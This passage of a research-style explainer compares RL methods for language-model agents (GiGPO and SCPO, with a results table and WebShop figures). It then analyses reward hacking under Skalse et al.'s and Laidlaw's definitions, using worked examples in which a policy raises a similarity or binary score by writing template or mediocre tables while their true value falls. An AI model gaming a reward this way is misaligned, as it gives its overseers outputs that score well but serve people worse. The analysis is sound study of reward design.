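| Method | All tasks | Tasks with two objects | "Look" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 76.4 | 67.5 |
| SCPO without the new-progress rule | 90.1 | 77.8 | 66.5 |
| SCPO | 93.7 | 90.9 | 88.6 |

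On WebShop, the success rate rose from 65.0% with GiGPO to 74.8% with SCPO. The GiGPO figures come from the original GiGPO paper, but Xu and colleagues used the same settings.

The new-progress rule seems to help most on the two harder kinds of task in the table. On three easier kinds, SCPO scored slightly higher without it. The evidence for the rule's overall 3.6-point benefit is modest, because each figure averages three runs and the full method's results had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Even without the rule, SCPO kept about half of its lead over GiGPO.

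SCPO's extra rewards don't cancel over an episode, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover them, but two other features limit the harm they can do. The total credit cannot grow with the number of repetitions, and whole attempts are still compared only by success or failure, so step credit never makes a failed attempt count as a success. The reference is also one of the policy's own successes, so partial credit is based on a method the policy can carry out.

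But if every attempt in a group fails, SCPO has no reference and gives no extra credit, so it doesn't help where rewards are sparsest. It also depends on the similarity model. In preliminary tests on mathematics and code, Xu and colleagues saw no clear improvement, which they attribute to the model's inability to tell a correct step from a subtly wrong one. The model would have the same difficulty with a table that has one wrong digit.

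### Why no similarity score is safe for every policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is almost impossible to meet when policies can choose outputs at random with any probabilities, as language models do. The proxy must then rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards must be constant.

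The earlier illustration shows why. Suppose only exact tables are useful. Switching from careful attempts to the template raises the expected graded reward from 0.55 to 0.80 but lowers the expected true reward from 0.10 to 0. The same can happen with any similarity score that ranks one wrong table above another, however small the gap. If two kinds of wrong table score 0.984 and 0.980, always writing the first kind gets a higher average reward than writing an exact table 19% of the time and the second kind otherwise. In this case, a score is unhackable only if it gives every wrong table the same reward, which leaves no partial credit.

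A binary reward can also be hacked if nearly correct tables are useful. Suppose an exact table is worth 1, a nearly correct one 0.9 and a useless one 0. A policy that always writes nearly correct tables gets a binary reward of 0. If it instead writes exact tables 10% of the time and useless ones otherwise, its average binary reward rises to 0.1, while the average true value of its tables falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

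A graded reward can rank every output correctly and still be gamed. Suppose a mediocre table is worth 0.2 but scores 0.8, while exact and useless tables correctly score 1 and 0. A policy that writes exact and useless tables equally often averages 0.5 in both score and value. Always writing the mediocre table raises the score to 0.8 and lowers the value to 0.2. To be unhackable, a similarity score would have to match the spacing of the true values as well as their order, and there is no particular reason to expect that from a formula based on counting edits.

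The theorem covers every possible policy, but a training run passes through only some of them. Skalse and colleagues show that nontrivial unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite or all the policies are deterministic. A score that is hackable in principle can therefore cause no problems in a particular run.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and others proposed in 2024. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. Again leaving aside the quirks in its code, TEDS would pass this test because the policy that maximises it copies every table exactly. It fails the stricter test because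 the expected score can rise while exact copies become rarer. If a model can't copy a table exactly, the highest-scoring policy it can reach may be the template, and then passing even the less strict test gives little reassurance.
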